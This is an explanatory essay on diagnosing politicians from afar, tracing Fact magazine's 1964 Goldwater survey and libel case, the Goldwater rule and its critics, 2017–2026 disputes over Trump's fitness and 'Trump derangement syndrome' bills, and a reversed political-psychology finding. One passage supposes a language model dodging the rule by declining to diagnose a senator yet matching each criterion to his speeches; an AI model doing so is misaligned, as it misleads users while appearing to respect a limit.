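Ralph Ginzburg, who edited and published the New York magazine *Fact*, watched the Republican convention of July 1964 with his managing editor, Warren Boroson. When Goldwater won the nomination, they decided to devote an issue to his mind. According to Judge Waterman's appeals court opinion in the libel suit that followed, *Barry M. Goldwater v. Ralph Ginzburg* (1969), Boroson wrote to the union leader Walter Reuther on 16 July, before he or Ginzburg had done any research. He told Reuther that the article would trace Goldwater's temper and rigidity to "deep-seated doubts about his masculinity".

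They then rented a mailing list and wrote to 12,356 psychiatrists, asking whether they thought Goldwater "psychologically fit to serve as President of the United States". The form had two boxes, with "No" printed before "Yes". The replies divided as follows, with percentages worked out from the counts in the court record:

| Answer | Number | Share of replies | Share of those asked |
|---|---|---|---|
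| No, unfit | 1,189 | 49.2% | 9.6% |
| Yes, fit | 657 | 27.2% | 5.3% |
| Did not know enough to say | 571 | 23.6% | 4.6% |
| No reply | 9,939 | n/a | 80.4% |

The three kinds of answer add up to the 2,417 replies that Waterman reports, and Time magazine printed the same figures. Martin-Joy (2015), in *Goldwater v. Ginzburg*, puts the replies at "over 1,800", which fits only the 1,846 psychiatrists who ticked yes or no. *Fact* announced on its cover that 1,189 psychiatrists considered Goldwater unfit. The count was accurate, but the 1,189 were just under half of those who replied and fewer than one in ten of those the magazine had asked.

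The four-fifths who didn't reply may have differed from those who did in almost any direction. Some presumably didn't reply because they thought the question improper, so the result left out the most cautious opinions. No one could check who had sent the 1,749 unsigned replies.

Ginzburg and Boroson had also told the psychiatrists what to look for. In their cover letter, they asked whether Goldwater seemed "callous to the downtrodden and needy", invited explanations of his "public temper-tantrums", and referred to "two nervous breakdowns" as fact. Ginzburg's only sources for the breakdowns were two magazine articles based on an interview with Goldwater's wife. She later testified that by "nervous breakdown" she had meant "just being overly tired", and denied describing more than one episode. Psychiatrists who believed the letter would have assessed Goldwater as a man with a psychiatric history,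 which he, his wife and his doctor all denied.

A sound survey would also have asked about Lyndon Johnson. Because *Fact* asked only about Goldwater, its figures cannot show how much the answers reflected a judgment about his mind and how much a preference for his opponent. The cover letter cited a *Medical Tribune* survey in which psychiatrists favoured Johnson over Goldwater by ten to one. It did not mention that they favoured Johnson by even more over the other leading Republicans, or that psychiatrists were the only medical specialty to choose Kennedy over Nixon in the newspaper's 1960 poll. By the time of the trial, Ginzburg had started a similar poll about Johnson, whose sanity he said he also had reason to doubt.

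The published comments mix medicine with dislike. Among those Time quoted, "chronic schizophrenic" is a diagnosis, and "grossly psychotic" and "paranoid" are at least clinical terms. "Cowardly" and "amoral and immoral" are moral judgments. "Mass murderer" accuses Goldwater of a crime, and "dangerous lunatic" is an insult that uses an outdated medical term. "Emotionally unstable" could be clinical or colloquial, because the diagnostic manual of the time listed an "emotionally unstable personality" and people also said it of anyone with a temper. *Fact* presented all the replies as "professional opinions". Waterman, who had the unedited replies, observed that some were professional psychiatric opinions and others only the political opinions of individual psychiatrists. Ginzburg said at the trial that he had meant the opinions of professional men.

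People ask chatbots similar questions. A model that directly answers "Can you explain his temper tantrums?" accepts that there were tantrums and that they need a psychological explanation. It would do better to ask or look up what happened first. It could also try the same question with an opposing politician's name and see whether its standard of evidence changes.

### Goldwater v. Ginzburg

Goldwater sued Ginzburg, Boroson and the magazine in September 1965, ten months after he lost the election. He demanded a million dollars in compensation and another million in punitive damages. New York law treated a false accusation of mental illness as libellous in itself, and traditionally the defendant had to prove the accusation true. The Supreme Court had changed this for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which required them to prove that the statement was false and that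 the publisher had made it with "actual malice".

A publisher acts with actual malice if it publishes a statement knowing that it is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Despite the name, ill will alone is not enough. The plaintiff must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, so an editor who detests a senator but believes what he prints can win, even if he has the facts wrong and was careless about checking them.

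Goldwater produced Air Force documents, his health records and his physician's testimony to show that the claims about him were false. Much of the evidence of malice came from Ginzburg's own files and testimony. Ginzburg had cut favourable remarks about Goldwater from the psychiatrists' letters, especially remarks that cast doubt on the alleged breakdowns. He had also added his own sentences and combined separate letters into one, usually without telling the reader. He marked 45 letters "name withheld", but 31 of them had arrived without a name. One psychiatrist had signed a letter criticizing the poll, and Ginzburg published it as "anonymous". He testified that he did this to save the writer embarrassment.

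Ginzburg made the main diagnosis himself. Boroson's draft had compared Goldwater to the "authoritarian personality", a type proposed by academic psychologists. Ginzburg took most of this out and concluded instead that Goldwater was paranoid and mentally ill. Ginzburg had taken two college courses in psychology, and no psychiatrist reviewed the article. He wrote that Goldwater's aides had begun to realize "how paranoid he was", but under questioning he couldn't name any aide who had done so.

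In August 1964 Walter Barton, medical director of the American Psychiatric Association, wrote to *Fact* that a physician gives an opinion on someone's mental condition within a doctor-patient relationship and after "a thorough clinical examination". He added that the association would do all it could to disavow the survey if the magazine published it. Ginzburg read the letter and published the survey anyway.

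After a fifteen-day trial, the jury awarded Goldwater one dollar in compensation, plus punitive damages of $25,000 against Ginzburg and $50,000 against the magazine. The appeals court upheld the verdict in July 1969, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year, with Justice Hugo Black dissenting.

The judges ruled against Ginzburg because of how he had assembled and altered his material. They did not hold that diagnosing a candidate from afar is libel. Waterman called Goldwater's mental and physical health "proper targets for investigation and for adverse comment", and considered knowledge of a candidate's stability crucial when a president controls nuclear weapons. An editor who had printed the replies intact, and had good reason to believe them, would have had a much stronger defence. Goldwater had not sued the psychiatrists who replied, so it was left to their profession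 to decide whether they had done anything wrong.

### The rule and its counterparts

The American Psychiatric Association adopted the Goldwater rule in 1973. It annotates a principle of medical ethics that asks physicians to contribute to their community and to public health, and it covers people who are in the public eye or have disclosed information about themselves through the media. A psychiatrist may share expertise about "psychiatric issues in general", such as by explaining on television what narcissistic personality disorder is and how doctors treat it. Under the rule, it is unethical for psychiatrists to give a professional opinion about such a person unless they have examined the person and obtained "proper authorization" to speak.

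Psychiatrists must have both examined a person and received permission before they give a professional opinion in public. A psychiatrist who has treated a senator for years must still keep quiet unless the senator agrees. If a senator invites a panel of psychiatrists to judge him from his speeches, they must also decline, because they have not examined him.

According to Martin-Joy, the first version of the rule prohibited only a diagnosis, and the association extended it to any professional opinion well before its disputed reinterpretation of 2017. The association regards "he has no mental illness" as a professional opinion, so the rule restrains a politician's defenders as well as his critics. It also rules out opinions such as Semyon Gluzman's finding that General Grigorenko was sane.

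The rule lets psychiatrists educate the public about mental disorders in general, which leaves a large loophole. A psychiatrist can list the nine criteria for narcissistic personality disorder right after a clip of a candidate. That is only general information, but viewers will conclude that the candidate has the disorder. A language model can do the same by declining to diagnose a senator and then matching each criterion to one of his speeches.

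Some psychiatrists assess people they have never met as part of their work. Jerrold Post, who had profiled foreign leaders for the CIA, presented a public profile of Saddam Hussein in 1990 because he thought that policymakers misunderstood Hussein and that lives were at risk. Post argued that withholding it "would have been unethical". In 2008 the association's ethics committee told Post, in answer to his question, that profiles of "historical figures" were acceptable if they served public or governmental understanding, appeared in a peer-reviewed scholarly setting and gave no clinical diagnosis. The committee didn't define a historical figure, and its opinions carry less weight than the association's official positions.

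Courts also ask psychiatrists for opinions based on documents. Benoit Mulsant, who chaired psychiatry at the University of Toronto, told CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, that everyone understands the limitations in such cases. He contrasted these court cases with an Ontario dispute that closely resembles the request about a brother-in-law's posts. An optician in a legal battle discovered that his opponents had paid a psychiatrist to assess his mental health from emails and a few other documents. The provincial regulator first found the psychiatrist's conduct appropriate, but after an appeal it decided that the psychiatrist should not have given the findings to a third party without the optician's consent.

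The American Psychological Association has no Goldwater rule, but its president, Susan McDaniel, argued in a 2016 letter to the *New York Times* that its existing ethics code has much the same effect. The code requires psychologists to base public statements on professional knowledge and to conduct an examination "adequate to support statements or conclusions". From this she inferred that psychologists should not publicly diagnose a living politician or celebrity they have never examined. Her version is narrower than the psychiatrists' rule because it covers only diagnosis, not every professional opinion, and it rests on her reading of general provisions.

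In 2017 the American Medical Association advised physicians of every specialty to refrain from "making clinical diagnoses" about public officials, celebrities and other people in the news whom they have not had the opportunity to examine. The American Psychoanalytic Association does not treat its members' political commentary as an ethical matter, though as an organization it comments only on issues and never on particular politicians. The Canadian Psychiatric Association told CMAJ in 2018 that it had no official position. These differences suggest that the professions agree fairly well about diagnosis but much less about other kinds of comment.

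### The reasons for the rule

The most obvious reason for the rule is that a diagnosis made at a distance could easily be wrong. In a statement that CMAJ quotes, the American Psychiatric Association said that nobody can properly diagnose a person from broadcasts, tweets and public remarks alone, because psychiatrists also need the person's history and records and a full examination of their mental state. The psychiatrists who replied to *Fact* had roughly the same public record to go on, but they split 1,189 to 657 on whether Goldwater was fit, so some of them must have been wrong. The critics' descriptions ranged from immaturity to schizophrenia. But the risk of error alone is a better argument for requiring psychiatrists to admit uncertainty than for a complete ban, particularly as the psychiatrists who examined Anders Breivik in person also disagreed. The risk applies in full to a language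 model, which cannot examine anyone.

Consent matters even when the diagnosis is correct. People tell doctors about their minds expecting to control who hears the result, and a psychiatrist who announces a diagnosis on television takes that control away. This argument is weaker for a candidate, who has asked voters to examine his life, than for the Ontario optician, who had not. A model should therefore be more careful with the brother-in-law than with the senator, although the Goldwater rule, as worded, covers only people with some public presence.

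A diagnosis used as an insult can also harm people who have the condition. "He's schizophrenic" works as a reason not to vote for someone only if listeners already think that people with schizophrenia are unfit for responsibility, and repeating it encourages them to keep thinking so. Neither Barton's letter nor the text of the rule mentions this harm, and how much political commentary adds to stigma is an empirical question that the Goldwater case cannot settle. Goldwater's testimony does show how stigma made the attack effective. According to Martin-Joy, he said that when people smiled at him in the street, he no longer knew whether they were being friendly or thinking that he was homosexual. At the time, psychiatry classified homosexuality as a disorder. The American Psychiatric Association dropped that classification in 1973, the same year it adopted the rule.

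The association also had its own reputation to protect. Martin-Joy calls the case an embarrassment to it, and Brendan Leier, a clinical ethicist in Alberta, told CMAJ that doctors who diagnose public figures on television risk looking like political advocates. Szasz's criticism supports Leier's point, since he cited the 1,189 psychiatrists as proof that organized psychiatry had become a weapon against people who did not share its "left-liberal" views. Critics can fairly object that a profession's wish to look neutral is a poor reason to withhold something the public needs to know. A similar concern applies to a language model, even though it has no professional association to embarrass, because people of every party bring it their medical questions. Someone who has watched it diagnose their candidate from a speech has less reason to trust what it tells them about their own depression.

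## Diagnosing a president and diagnosing his critics, 2017–2026

Donald Trump's election in 2016 revived the dispute over diagnosis at a distance. Since 2017 some clinicians have argued that Trump is mentally unfit to be president, and some of his supporters have argued that intense hostility to him is an illness. Both groups seek psychiatric support for a political conclusion, so they have to say what evidence of a dysfunction they have, apart from opinions and conduct that they dislike.

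### The 2017 book and the wider rule

In October 2017 the forensic psychiatrist Bandy Lee published *The Dangerous Case of Donald Trump*, a collection of essays by 27 psychiatrists, psychologists and other professionals. They argued that Trump's mental state endangered the country and that the emergency obliged them to speak. Lee said that she and her colleagues were not diagnosing him and mainly wanted him to be evaluated urgently. Some contributors discussed particular disorders anyway, and they disagreed about which one he had. Barton Swaim, who reviewed the book for the *Wall Street Journal*, thought the disagreement gave little confidence in psychiatry or in the book. The disagreement counts against the diagnoses but less against the warning, since two engineers can agree that a bridge is unsafe and disagree about which part will fail.

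In March 2017, before the book appeared, the American Psychiatric Association's ethics committee explained that "professional opinion" in the Goldwater rule covered any comment on a person's emotions, speech or behaviour that draws on a psychiatrist's training, even if it names no disorder. A member could still call a president a liar, as any citizen might, but could not say as a psychiatrist that his speech had become disorganized.

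Psychiatric Times' *Some Foolish Psychiatric Diagnoses* describes the 2017 decision as strengthening the rule. Lee (2026), in *America's Presidential Psychiatric Emergency and the Closing Window*, calls it "extraordinary corruption". She alleges that the association changed its guidelines to suit the incoming government and then received federal money that let it buy a new headquarters. She offers no document or witness connecting the change to the money. Even if her allegation is false, the wider reading of the rule has a drawback, because it silences a careful member who only wants to say that a president should see a neurologist.

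### What an interview adds

In *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule* (2016), psychiatrists Jerome Kroll and Claire Pouncey dispute the usual opening argument for the rule, that nobody can reach a sound judgment without an interview. They reply that psychiatrists routinely make judgments without one. Insurance reviewers decide from files whether a stranger needs hospital care, and experts in malpractice suits after a suicide diagnose the dead patient from charts. Until a few years before the article appeared, candidates for board certification had to assess someone from a videotape. Kroll and Pouncey add that people in interviews try to control the impression they make and often leave things out.

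The psychologists Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam (2017) made a broader case in *The Goldwater Rule*. They reviewed research on assessment and concluded that the rule rested on "dubious scientific assumptions". They thought earlier debates had overlooked "L data", the record a person leaves over a lifetime. Lilienfeld said in a summary from Emory University (2017) that a direct examination is often unnecessary when the assessor has other valid sources, such as interviews with family and friends.

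A president leaves an unusually long record, with decades of interviews, lawsuits and posts. Unlike a single interview, this record can show whether he has always talked a certain way or only recently started. Remote observation has also worked in neurology. James Parkinson, who in 1817 described the disease now named after him, saw one of his cases only from across the street.

An observer can see a tremor from a distance, but not an overactive thyroid or a new prescription. Kroll and Pouncey's examples also differ from watching a president on television. The insurance reviewer and the courtroom expert read notes by people who examined the patient, and they work under a court's authority or some other form of consent, as the ethics committee pointed out in 2017. The videotapes showed diagnostic interviews rather than rallies. One of the examples also supports the other side. Around 1970,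 researchers showed filmed interviews with the same patients to American and British psychiatrists, and the differences in their diagnoses made American psychiatrists reconsider how much their theories had biased them.

Bias is a greater problem with a president, because nobody can assess him without knowing who he is. A psychiatrist who judges Trump has probably voted for or against him, and watching more footage will not correct for that. Clinicians who took Lilienfeld's argument seriously could recruit raters from both parties, give them transcripts from different decades in random order, and report how far they agreed. Lilienfeld himself asked for a "high threshold" and a proper investigation before anyone spoke, according to Tumolo, who reported on the review for a clinical news site. A long public record gives fair support to claims about traits or change over time, but much weaker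 support to a diagnosis, which requires ruling out other causes.

### Etiquette or ethics

Kroll and Pouncey also argue that the rule is a matter of etiquette rather than ethics. Other parts of the association's code already protect patients' confidences, and the code encourages psychiatrists to advise governments and educate the public. They think the rule adds only protection for the profession's image, and that no member should have to put that image above conscience. They say the rule is itself unethical if it suppresses discussion of dangerous leaders.

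They also found its defenders inconsistent. Richard Friedman, a psychiatrist who writes for the *New York Times*, criticized colleagues in 2011 for commenting on Dominique Strauss-Kahn, the former head of the International Monetary Fund. In the same article, he suggested that Muammar Qaddafi of Libya had "malignant narcissism". In 2012 Keith Ablow, the psychiatrist on Fox News, argued that Newt Gingrich's infidelities might make him a stronger president. The association did not refer Ablow for investigation, and it has no power over psychiatrists who are not members.

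Paul Appelbaum, a Columbia University psychiatrist and former president of the association, defended the rule in the same journal in 2017. He made the familiar points about error and consent, and also argued that seeing psychiatrists use diagnoses this way may make people hesitate to seek treatment. That harm doesn't depend on how powerful the target is, though the argument would be stronger with figures on how many people this deters.

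Kroll and Pouncey are right that a flat ban treats a careful scholar the same as a talk-show guest. But most viewers can't tell the two apart either, and both have the authority of a medical degree.

### The duty to warn

Lee and her colleagues said they had a "duty to warn", a phrase that comes from a California case. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

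In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), her parents' lawsuit, the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The therapist may do that by warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps, so lawyers usually call this a duty to protect.

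The court derived the duty from the relationship between therapist and patient. Without that relationship, American law generally does not require anyone to control a stranger or warn his victims. Trump is not Lee's patient, so *Tarasoff* imposes no legal duty on her, and the American Psychiatric Association has taken the same position. Poddar's psychologist also knew about a threat that Tarasoff did not, whereas anyone can read a president's threats soon after he posts them. A psychiatrist can add only a judgment about how seriously to take them, and the association told the court in *Tarasoff* that therapists could not reliably predict violence.

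The duty may still hold as a moral analogy. According to Kroll and Pouncey, the former CIA profiler Jerrold Post compared his warning about Saddam Hussein to a *Tarasoff* warning. They pointed out that Post could have been wrong about Hussein as easily as others had been about Goldwater, and with worse consequences. Lilienfeld and colleagues avoid the legal difficulty by proposing a "duty to inform", though they describe something closer to a permission than a duty. In select cases, psychologists with suitable expertise could offer an opinion on a public figure's mental health, with appropriate caveats.

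### Danger without a diagnosis

Lee and her fellow psychiatrist James Gilligan say their warning does not depend on any diagnosis. According to Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, they compare the warning to the assessments courts request when a violent offender may reoffend. Lee argues that dangerousness depends on the situation, not the person.

A commentator can describe a danger without diagnosing anyone, for example by pointing out that a president has threatened to destroy a country, that he can order a nuclear launch alone, and that no official has the authority to countermand the order. A historian or a constitutional lawyer could make the same points without psychiatric training. Forensic psychiatrists have learned about risk mostly from offenders and patients, whose later assaults researchers can count, and nobody has a comparable sample of presidents. If the danger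 comes from the situation, the remedy may be to change the situation. Congress could require a second official's consent to a launch, whoever is president.

Jeffrey Lieberman, another former president of the association, responded by comparing Lee and Gilligan to the Nazi and Soviet psychiatrists who used bogus diagnoses against enemies of the state. The comparison fails on the most important point, because Soviet psychiatrists served a government that could lock up its critics, while Lee was criticizing the head of a government and had no such power.

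Her reasoning sometimes resembles theirs. In November 2026, after Trump's party had lost the midterm elections and he appeared to accept the result, Lee wrote that his fixation on building an arch and a ballroom showed the degree of his denial and pain, which would soon turn into rage. A theory that counts both calm and anger as signs of illness is hard to refute, as was the Moscow theory, which predicted that patients would seem well. Readers can, however, check Lee's forecast of rage.

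Some of her opponents use clinical words just as freely. *Perspectives of Inner Paint*, a commentary on the website Psychotherapy.net, objects to clinicians who diagnose someone they have never met, then attributes "grandiosity" and "lack of insight" to those clinicians.

Allen Frances, who led the work on the fourth edition of the DSM, objected on different grounds in a 2017 letter to the *New York Times*. He said that he had written the criteria for narcissistic personality disorder and that Trump did not meet them. The disorder requires distress or impairment, and in Frances's view Trump caused distress in others and was rewarded for his grandiosity. He thought that bad behaviour was rarely a sign of mental illness and that comparing Trump to mentally ill people insulted those who behaved well. He also thought that Trump's opponents needed to respond politically.

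His letter is also a professional opinion about a man he had not examined, so it conflicts with the rule as much as Lee's warnings do. His argument depends on what counts as impairment, since a rich man can pay other people to deal with the results of conduct that would get most people fired. Still, Frances identified a gap in many remote diagnoses, which list reckless or cruel acts without showing that any of them is a symptom. His objection is weaker against a claim of dementia, because failing memory is a dysfunction however successful the person has been.

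### The statement by 36 clinicians

By 2026 cognitive decline had become a central part of the case against Trump. On 30 April Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, put a statement by 36 clinicians into the Congressional Record (2026), and the clinicians publicized it on 5 May. They wrote that Trump's mental state had deteriorated since a similar statement in 2024, called him "mentally unfit" and urged leaders to take steps to remove him from office.

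The 36 used fewer labels than some of their colleagues. They acknowledged that none of them had examined Trump and wrote that a formal diagnosis was "not our role". Their press release, IPPNW's *Medical Experts Declare President Too Unstable to Remain in Office* (2026), repeats that they offered no diagnoses. Earlier that month, four psychiatrists and the economist Jeffrey Sachs had written to congressional leaders after Trump threatened Iran, as Common Dreams reported. Their letter, which appears in Pearls and Irritations' *Urgent warning to Congressional leaders* (2026), attributed to him the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Psychologists study these as personality traits, and the DSM does not list the triad as a disorder.

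But the signatories used the phrase "professional opinion" three times, and the Goldwater rule uses the same phrase. Any members of the association who signed were therefore at odds with the rule's text, even without the 2017 interpretation. Kroll and Pouncey both signed, as did at least seven contributors to Lee's book. Another signatory, Justin Frank, had earlier published psychoanalytic books about George W. Bush and Barack Obama, so he has applied his method to presidents of both parties. The signatories say that they include Republicans and Democrats, but the list does not give anyone's party. *Medical Experts Call For President Donald Trump’s Immediate Removal from Office* (2026), on Ralph Nader's website, describes all 36 as mental health experts, although at least six list careers in emergency medicine, general medicine or public health.

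The signs that they cite vary greatly as evidence:

| What the signatories cite | How they interpret it | What else a reader would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Rambling speech and factual confusions | Marked cognitive deterioration | How he spoke in earlier decades, and his results on cognitive tests |
| Apparent sleep during public proceedings | Marked cognitive deterioration | His hours, medication and any sleep disorder |
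| 150 social media posts in one night | "Manic-like" activity and loss of self-control | Who wrote them, and how often he has done this before |
| Images of himself as Pope and as a combat pilot | Grandiose and delusional beliefs | Whether he believes them or meant to joke or provoke |
| A claim that only his "own morality" constrains him | Grandiose and delusional beliefs | Whether it is a belief about his powers or a boast |

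Changes in speech and alertness are the best evidence on the list, because they could indicate a dysfunction whatever the person's politics, and a neurologist could investigate them with old recordings and an examination. The Pope image is poor evidence of a delusion, because posting a picture does not show that the person believes it. The signatories also list threats of violence and the use of emergency powers against opponents. These are serious matters for Congress and the courts, but they are conduct, so Frances's objection applies to them.

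The signatories recount that in August 1974 Richard Nixon was wandering the White House at night, sleepless, drunk and talking to portraits of past presidents. His chief of staff, Alexander Haig, alerted the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, who ordered that any military command from Nixon go first through himself or Henry Kissinger. In their account, these officials acted on Nixon's behaviour without needing a diagnosis. If a user asks about the 2026 statement, a model can likewise explain who signed it, what the signatories observed and which inferences remain open, without deciding whether Trump is ill.

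### From a columnist's joke to two bills

The idea that hostility to a president is an illness began as satire. Charles Krauthammer, a newspaper columnist who had once practised psychiatry, described "the acute onset of paranoia in otherwise normal people" in reaction to George W. Bush in *Bush Derangement Syndrome is beginning to spread* (Krauthammer, 2003). He was mocking Howard Dean, then the leading Democratic candidate for president, who had mentioned a theory that the Saudis warned Bush before the attacks of September 11. Dean had called the theory interesting but said nobody could prove it. Krauthammer jokingly invited readers to send donations for a cure to the Republican National Committee.

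Krauthammer disapproved of seriously diagnosing people from a distance. When a *New Republic* writer suggested in 2007 that heart disease had left Vice President Dick Cheney demented, he replied in *Deviation from liberalism is hardly a mental disorder* (Krauthammer, 2007) that she had to show a psychiatric disorder before explaining its cause. He compared her article to the Goldwater poll and jokingly diagnosed her with the "Cheney Variant" of his syndrome.

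The Fulcrum credits the columnist Esther Goldberg with coining "Trump derangement syndrome" in August 2015, and reports that Trump has used the phrase at least 90 times on his platform Truth Social. In a 2017 column that the Sun Journal carried, Krauthammer wrote that people with Trump derangement syndrome could not distinguish "legitimate policy differences" from "signs of psychic pathology". He was referring to critics who called Trump's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement a traitorous act of war. Even if he was right about them, he was describing an error of judgment, which people can make without being ill.

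In March 2025 five Republican state senators introduced *SF 2589* (Minnesota Legislature, 2025), which would have added Trump derangement syndrome to Minnesota's definition of mental illness. They took their definition almost word for word from Krauthammer's two columns, without the jokes, and added that the condition may show itself in intense verbal hostility toward Trump and in violence against his supporters or anything that symbolizes him. The bill would have changed two sections of state law. One section otherwise relies on the standard diagnostic manuals, and the wording added there did not require any impairment. The bill would not have changed the separate chapter on civil commitment, so it would not by itself have put anyone in hospital.

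CBS News' *Minnesota Republicans' bill to define "Trump derangement syndrome" as mental illness* reported complaints that the bill trivialized mental health care, whether or not its authors were serious. Democrats controlled the state senate, and Straight Arrow News' *Minn. GOP wants to classify ‘Trump-induced hysteria’ as a mental illness* described the bill as unlikely to advance. According to FastDemocracy's *Trump Derangement Syndrome addition to the definition of mental illness*, the bill went to the health committee, and the only later action was to remove one author's name. It died when the legislative session ended in 2026, although it was the most viewed bill listed on LegiScan's *Minnesota Legislature* page.

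In May 2025 Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced the *Trump Derangement Syndrome Research Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress. The bill would direct the National Institutes of Health to study the condition's origins, effects and possible treatments, and to look for "patient zero". In his office's announcement, *Rep. Warren Davidson Introduces the Trump Derangement Syndrome (TDS) Research Act* (2025), Davidson blamed the syndrome for divided families and two assassination attempts on Trump.

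Davidson's bill defines the syndrome by "intense emotional or cognitive reactions" to Trump, his actions or his public presence. Read literally, that includes a supporter's intense joy at a rally. The bill also states that unverified claims about Trump have "fueled" the condition, although the research is supposed to find the causes. Researchers could usefully study how anger at politicians affects families, but they would have to include the followers and opponents of more than one politician. PolicySoup's *TDS Research Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in committee. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

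### What a new diagnosis must show

Carole Lieberman, a different psychiatrist from Jeffrey Lieberman, wants the syndrome added to the DSM. According to WMAL's *Psychiatrist Says TDS Has Turned ‘Deadly Serious’* (2026), a Washington Times report, she met the American Psychiatric Association's chief executive in late October 2026 to argue for this. She says that people with the syndrome project their past experiences onto Trump and blame him for what has happened to them, and that some stop seeing friends or family. She also attributes some of the assassination attempts to the syndrome. She thinks an official diagnosis would bring more people into treatment.

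In 1970 the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed five kinds of evidence for a diagnosis: a clear clinical description, laboratory findings, criteria that separate it from other disorders, follow-up of patients over time and studies of families. Few accepted diagnoses satisfy all five. The American Psychiatric Association now accepts proposals for new disorders at any time. Proponents must show that clinicians can apply the criteria reliably, that the diagnosis is valid and useful, and that it does not largely overlap with existing ones. They must also show that its benefits outweigh its harms, including harm to people who are misdiagnosed with it.

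Prolonged grief disorder, which the association added in 2022, met these requirements even though critics feared it would turn mourning into an illness. Like Lieberman's syndrome, it is a reaction to something outside the person. Its proponents had symptom scales, studies that distinguished it from depression, and trials of a therapy designed for it. An adult can be diagnosed only if the death occurred at least a year ago, at least three of eight symptoms have been present nearly every day for the past month, and the grief clearly exceeds what the person's culture would expect.

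A diagnosis is reliable if two clinicians who see the same person agree on it. Researchers usually measure this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Even established diagnoses can score low, as major depression did in the DSM-5 field trials, with a kappa of only 0.28. Researchers could not run such a trial for Trump derangement syndrome, because its proponents have not agreed on what it is. The Minnesota senators described paranoia, and Davidson described intense reactions. Lieberman said in March 2025 that the symptoms "mirror mass psychosis" (Tyla, 2025), but by the following year she was describing projection, which psychoanalysts find in people who are in full contact with reality.

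The proposal also lacks evidence of a distinct course. Lieberman says the syndrome began about ten years ago, but that date only marks Trump's entry into politics. She would need to follow patients over time to learn how long the condition lasts, whether it recurs, and whether it ends when Trump leaves office. IBTimes UK's *Psychiatrist Warns Trump Derangement Syndrome Is 'Deadly Serious' and Requires APA Recognition* (2026) calls the proposal scientifically unproven.

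Existing diagnoses may already cover the people she wants to help, who could then get treatment without a new entry in the manual. The psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert, who practises in Manhattan and Washington, sees patients whose preoccupation with Trump costs them sleep and strains their relationships. HotAir's *Psychotherapist Opens Up About Trump Derangement Syndrome* (2025), a post on a conservative blog, reports that about 75 per cent of his patients have such an obsession. Alpert says that these patients come from across the political spectrum and that their symptoms fit anxiety and obsessive-compulsive patterns. In Fox News' *Psychotherapist on treating patients with ‘Trump Derangement Syndrome’*, he repeats that the syndrome is not a legitimate psychiatric diagnosis, even though he calls it "the defining pathology of our political era".

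Lieberman's supporters also cite a poll of 1,250 registered voters from October 2026. According to WMAL, 38 per cent had experienced reactions that would qualify as the syndrome, and 22 per cent had seen threats or aggression linked to negative feelings about Trump. The second figure counts witnesses, so one aggressive person could account for many of them. The first suggests that the pollsters' definition includes a lot of ordinary anger. If it fits more than a third of registered voters, it fits tens of millions of people, almost none of whom will ever attack anyone, so using the label to predict violence would produce almost entirely false positives.

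There is also little evidence of impairment. Someone who stops visiting a brother over politics may regret it later, but a clinician would need to see more, such as an inability to work. The Minnesota Legislature's bill is also flawed because it lists as a symptom an inability to distinguish policy differences from signs of mental illness in Trump. A clinician who used the bill's definition could cite the 36 signatories' statement as a symptom without first finding out whether they were right.

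### One powerful man and an open-ended group

People who diagnose Trump and people who diagnose his critics have both treated political conduct as a symptom, without the examination findings that a diagnosis requires. But the clinicians who call Trump unfit are making a claim about one man, who holds enormous power and has been a public figure for decades. They cite recognized kinds of illness, such as cognitive decline, so they don't have to validate a new disorder. Doctors could examine him, and the White House could publish the results. If the clinicians are wrong, he can reply to an audience of millions. Voters also have a legitimate interest in whether a president can do the job.

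Commentators can turn a claim about Trump into one about his supporters. *Perspectives of Inner Paint* accuses the clinicians of contempt for the 60 million people who voted for him. A clinician or a model can avoid this by drawing conclusions only about the person the evidence concerns, since a president's scan or memory test would not be evidence about the people who elected him.

Unlike a diagnosis of the president, "Trump derangement syndrome" is applied to a group. People are included for expressing an opinion strongly, but nobody has defined how strongly. An examination could not rule the syndrome out, because hostility to Trump is itself the symptom. The Loop's *Is 'Trump Derangement Syndrome' a genuine mental illness?* notes that nobody has yet been institutionalized because of the label, and that politicians face no ethical rule like the one that restrains psychiatrists. But if a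 teacher's former husband used the label against her in a custody dispute, she would not have a president's press office or decades of footage to help her rebut it.

A model can therefore apply one standard to both questions and still give different answers. If a user asks whether Trump has dementia, the model can decline to diagnose him and report any published test results, the observations clinicians have cited and the objections to them. If a user asks whether Trump's critics have a syndrome, the model can say that neither the DSM nor the ICD lists one and explain where the phrase came from. It should give corresponding answers about a Democratic president and his critics.

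## Research on whether political groups differ in mental health

"Are liberals mentally ill?" is usually an insult, but researchers can investigate whether people who hold a political view, which is not itself a disorder, have more depression or anxiety on average than people who reject it. Psychologists have looked for such differences since the 1940s, and at first they mostly expected to find more psychological problems among people on the right. In recent American surveys, people on the left report worse mental health. One widely cited result in this field mistakenly reversed the two sides.

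### The reversed result

Verhulst, Eaves and Hatemi (2012), in *Correlation not Causation*, tested the common assumption that personality, which forms early, leads people to adopt particular political attitudes later. They used survey answers on both from an American and an Australian study from the 1980s and 1990s, and concluded that the two are correlated but that personality does not cause political attitudes.

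They also reported that people who scored higher on "psychoticism" were more conservative, and that people who scored higher on neuroticism or social desirability (the tendency to claim virtues one doesn't have) were more liberal. All three findings were backwards. According to Retraction Watch, a site that follows corrections in science, the mistake was in the project's codebook, which records what each number in the data means. The researchers had read high scores on the political questions as conservative when they were liberal.

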